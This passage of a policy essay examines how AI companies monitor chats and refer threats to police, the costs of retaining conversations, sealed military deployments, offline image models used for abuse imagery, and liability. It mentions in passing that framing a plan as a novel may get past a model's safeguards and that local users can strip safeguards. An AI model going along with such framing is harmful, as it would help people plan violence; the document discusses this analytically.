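O'Leary told Solomon that OpenAI had made its criteria for contacting the police more flexible. A user no longer had to mention the target, means and timing of an attack for OpenAI to contact them, and under the new rules OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June.

She also wrote that OpenAI had begun refining the criteria with outside experts "several months ago". Global News asked exactly when the changes took effect, but had received no answer by publication. The date matters because if OpenAI loosened its rules before the shooting, it could have applied the new rules to accounts it had already banned. In March, Solomon asked the company to do something similar by reassessing every message it had flagged in the past year, according to *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026).

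Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) describes further changes that OpenAI announced on 30 October. ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for asking. If recent chats contain warning signs of violence, it will also be more cautious about information that someone could misuse. OpenAI is working to apply those stricter limits to anyone it predicts is under 18. These measures change what the chatbot tells people, so they could also work in a service whose operator does not read conversations, provided the software has access to enough of the user's history.

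### Arrests after a company's report

In another case, OpenAI did report a user to the FBI. 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese report based on *USA Today*, describes a 25-year-old Florida man who began telling ChatGPT about a break-up in March 2026. He wrote that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. In May, federal agents gave the local sheriff two months of his messages.

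The sheriff's officers then visited the woman. She described his jealous and controlling behaviour and showed them screenshots of threats he had sent her. The police arrested him that month, and in August he pleaded guilty to three charges, including aggravated stalking and written threats to kill. He received eight years' probation.

This case is better evidence for monitoring than a company's own list of successes, because the woman and her screenshots confirmed that the danger went beyond the chatbot. But it also shows how slow the process can be. 박 (2026) reports in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* that the man described the plan in March, so his deadline had probably passed weeks before the sheriff received the messages. His lawyer later said that he owned no guns, although he had told ChatGPT that he had bought several. Nobody can say whether the arrest prevented a murder, but it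 may at least have ended the harassment.

A second Florida case is harder to interpret. *Anthropic signale une menace à Claude, une femme arrêtée* (Nacer, 2026) reports that deputies arrested a woman after Anthropic told the police about a threat in her conversation with Claude. According to the sheriff, she said she used the AI as a diary. Someone who was only venting would say this, but someone planning violence might also say it to avoid prosecution.

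OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) acknowledges that people discuss violence for fictional, historical, political and personal reasons. Reviewers need time to tell these apart. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that couldn't keep up with the disturbing messages. One former reviewer felt that she "read people's diaries for a living".

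Mistakes can be dangerous for the person reported. Christakis cites an armed police call-out in Strasbourg in April 2026 as one example of what is at stake when companies decide whether to report a chat. If a company misreads a joke or a short story, armed officers may arrive at the home of someone who doesn't know why they are there.

The conversations in the Florida State University case matter mainly as evidence after the shooting. The shooting took place in April 2025, and a year later Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI. In *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats*, Christakis and Swire group the case with others that depend on what a company knew, or should have known, about its system. If OpenAI had kept no chats, investigators would have had to look for them on the suspect's devices.

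### The cost of keeping conversations

People can also obtain stored conversations for reasons unrelated to preventing violence. In December 2025, a federal court in Manhattan ordered OpenAI to give 20 million ChatGPT conversations to the opposing lawyers in a copyright case involving the *New York Times*. Christakis writes that the conversations overwhelmingly belonged to people with no part in the dispute.

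Within three months, in Christakis's words, the demand had grown to "a further 108 million de-identified conversations in all". This could mean 108 million in total, or 128 million including the first 20 million. A court order covered the 20 million, but the larger figure was only a demand. De-identified conversations have had names and similar details removed, but a patient who mentions her rare disease, her job and her village may still be easy to recognise.

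Governments ask for far less than the 20 million conversations in the copyright order. Between July and December 2025, OpenAI received 75 government requests for the content of conversations and disclosed data from 84 accounts in response. Those accounts would have had to average about 240,000 conversations each to match the order. But government demand is growing. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 content requests for the first half of 2026, nearly double the number in the previous six months, and 28 emergency requests, up from 10.

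EFF argues that police and private litigants will eventually seek whatever data a company stores. It is particularly worried about "reverse" warrants, which require a company to identify everyone who typed a given search term. If the police asked an AI company for everyone who had asked how much of a common drug would kill an adult, the list might include a would-be poisoner, but it would also include nurses and crime novelists who had asked the same question.

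These cases support the claim that removing access protects people. A company that never had a readable copy of the 20 million conversations could not have handed them over. But without readable conversations, OpenAI could not have seen the Florida man's threats either, and his former girlfriend also needed protection.

### Sealed government systems

Some government agencies run AI models on closed networks that the developer can't enter. In its dispute with the US Defense Department over being labelled a supply chain risk, Anthropic stated that it has no access to the department's Claude prompts and can't alter or shut down a model running on those networks. The lack of access protects military secrets. It also helped Anthropic answer the suspicion that it might sabotage the department's work, since sabotage would be difficult without access.

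The same arrangement prevents Anthropic from finding out how the department uses Claude. During the war on Iran in 2026, an American strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) cites press reports that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The military's targeting system, Maven, reportedly ran Claude at the time. According to The Next Web (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision, and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike.

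His answer shows that a developer may be unable to investigate a possible failure of its own model, even when people have died. It isn't evidence that Claude contributed to the deaths, but if Claude had misread an old map, for example, Anthropic couldn't have looked for the error in the prompts and corrected it for other users.

The Defense Department controls the system and can keep records of its use, so it may be able to investigate, but it would be investigating its own conduct. By 26 November, it had not released its findings on the strike. The public therefore depends on the department's willingness to investigate and publish the results.

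### Abuse images from models on private computers

When someone downloads an image model and runs it at home, neither the developer nor any provider sees what it produces. Britain's Internet Watch Foundation warned in October 2023 that offenders could legally download everything they needed and make images offline, where nobody could detect them. It had found more than 20,000 AI-generated images posted to a single dark-web forum in one month. Analysts examined the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be criminal and judged that nearly 3,000 broke British law.

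The count shows that people were making and sharing such images on a large scale. It doesn't show how many images offenders made but never posted, or which tool made each one, because a picture on a forum seldom comes with a reliable record of the program that made it. Some may have come from hosted services. The main argument against local models is that a person who controls the model can remove its safeguards, with no company in a position to notice.

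A hosted service can at least report the abuse it finds. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the American child-protection body NCMEC in the first half of 2026, while a program running on someone's own computer sends none. But this difference is little evidence of where most abuse occurs, since OpenAI looks for it and a local program can't.

Keeping data on the device protects an offender's privacy as well as everyone else's, but it doesn't help the children in the pictures. Investigators can still find the images when someone shares them or when the police seize a computer. Before releasing a model, developers can also keep abuse images out of the training data and test how easily users can defeat the safeguards.

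### Liability for what a company knows

*OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports that OpenAI faces 41 lawsuits over the shooting. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, relies on a California case that requires psychotherapists to protect people whom their patients threaten. He argues that OpenAI had a similar duty because ChatGPT played a therapist-like role for some users.

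OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist and that it had no duty to warn anyone. It also argues that conversations with AI have the same constitutional protection as books and video games. The first argument is about whether the company should have called the police, and the second whether a court can hold it responsible for what the chatbot wrote.

Christakis and Swire point out that in cases like these, companies have an incentive to monitor their services less, because careful monitoring creates more evidence that they knew of a danger. Suppose two companies run the same model. One has reviewers who read an alarming chat and recommend calling the police, but a manager overrules them. The other has designed its service so that nobody can read the chat. If both users then attack someone, the first company is easier to sue because the victims can quote its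 reviewers, even though it tried harder to prevent violence.

A company might therefore choose a sealed design like Incognito Chat partly to protect itself. Users would still get real privacy, but a low number of threats in the company's transparency report could mean either that few users are dangerous or that the company can't see the ones who are.

Plaintiffs can still argue that a company should have known, which makes the service's design and testing relevant. A court could ask whether the company tested how its model responds to a self-described minor who wants help with ammunition, whether calling the plan a novel got past the safeguards, and whether the company fixed the problems it found. The court could answer those questions from test records, without reading users' conversations.

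Proving that the model's advice led to a particular attack is harder. The plaintiffs would need the model's actual answers, which they might never get if neither the company nor the user's phone kept a copy. A duty to test also can't replace a warning about a particular person, because even if a model refuses every request for help with a murder, the intended victim doesn't learn about the request.

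### Arguments over a duty to monitor and report

American law already permits companies to tell the authorities when they reasonably believe that someone is in immediate danger of death or serious injury. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025) considers whether companies should also have clear duties to report. It addresses catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure, so a law based on it might not have covered Tumbler Ridge.

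One option is to copy the rule for child abuse material. An American service that finds such material must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, but doesn't have to look for it. That distinction helped the rule survive challenges under the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable government searches. If the law ordered companies to search, a court might treat them as agents of the government.

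A reporting duty could help companies deal with banned users who move to another AI service, because a central body that receives each company's reports can warn the others. But a company that must report whatever it finds may decide to look less, or move its models onto users' devices. A duty to report, combined with the incentive that Christakis and Swire describe, could leave the authorities knowing less than before.

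A duty to keep records would close that gap. De Mello Barreto compares it to the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which made American banks record customers' identities and transactions and report some of the larger ones. The Supreme Court upheld that law in 1974, partly because the government still needed legal process to obtain the records. But a chat may reveal more than a bank statement, which may show that someone paid a clinic but not why she went or what she has not told her husband. In 2018, the Court gave stronger protection to phone location data because it reveals so much about a person, and the Court might treat chats the same way.

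De Mello Barreto therefore suggests that software look only for a few defined signs of catastrophic misuse, that the company delete records after a fixed period, and that the police be barred from using what they find to pursue lesser offences. These limits would reduce the harm to ordinary users. The last would be hard to maintain, because few politicians would want to defend the police for ignoring a planned school shooting that didn't count as catastrophic.

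EFF wants the government to get a warrant before it reads anyone's chats, which means showing a judge good reason to suspect a crime. When a company volunteers a conversation, no judge reviews the decision. That is easiest to defend in an emergency, when someone could die during the delay. OpenAI's looser criteria may lead it to report more real plans, but they also make its referrals less like the clear emergencies for which the emergency exception exists.

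Canadian ministers told OpenAI after the shooting that they would change the law if the company didn't change its practices, according to The Logic. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, the law professor Michael Geist (2026) argues for more openness about how AI companies handle such cases rather than more police reports. Publishing their criteria wouldn't expose anyone's chats, but it would show attackers what to avoid saying.

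### What case reports leave out

People know about Tumbler Ridge because the attack happened, and about the man in Florida because he went to court. They seldom hear about someone the police questioned over a short story, or someone who wrote a threat, calmed down and hurt nobody. Sealed services may produce no comparable cases, because nobody can find the conversation afterwards. A lack of scandals involving Incognito Chat would therefore be poor evidence that nobody misuses it.

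Hindsight also makes a warning look clearer than it was. Suppose OpenAI's reviewers see 1,000 accounts a year as alarming as Van Rootselaar's, and two of those users later attack someone. Reporting all 1,000 would send the police to 998 people who would have harmed nobody. If a police visit stops an attack half the time, the reports would prevent an average of one attack a year. The case for reporting every account would be much stronger if there were only 50 of them, with the same two attackers. Outsiders can't estimate how many such accounts there really are, though OpenAI may be able to.

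Solomon's request to reassess old messages could become a fair test of judgement. OpenAI could mix the chats from Van Rootselaar's first account with those from 99 other banned accounts and remove anything that identified her. Experts who didn't know which account was hers would then choose which to report. If most of them chose hers and only a few others, the decision in June was probably a bad mistake. If they chose 60 accounts, it was a hard decision that happened to turn out terribly.

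There is also no public count of harms prevented or people wrongly reported. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no baseline for its figure of over 200 referrals. The referrals could concern planned murders, angry diary entries, or both. OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, according to Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*. Readers could judge the referrals much better if the report gave the number that police found credible, the number of people police cleared, and the time each warning took to reach an officer who could act on it.
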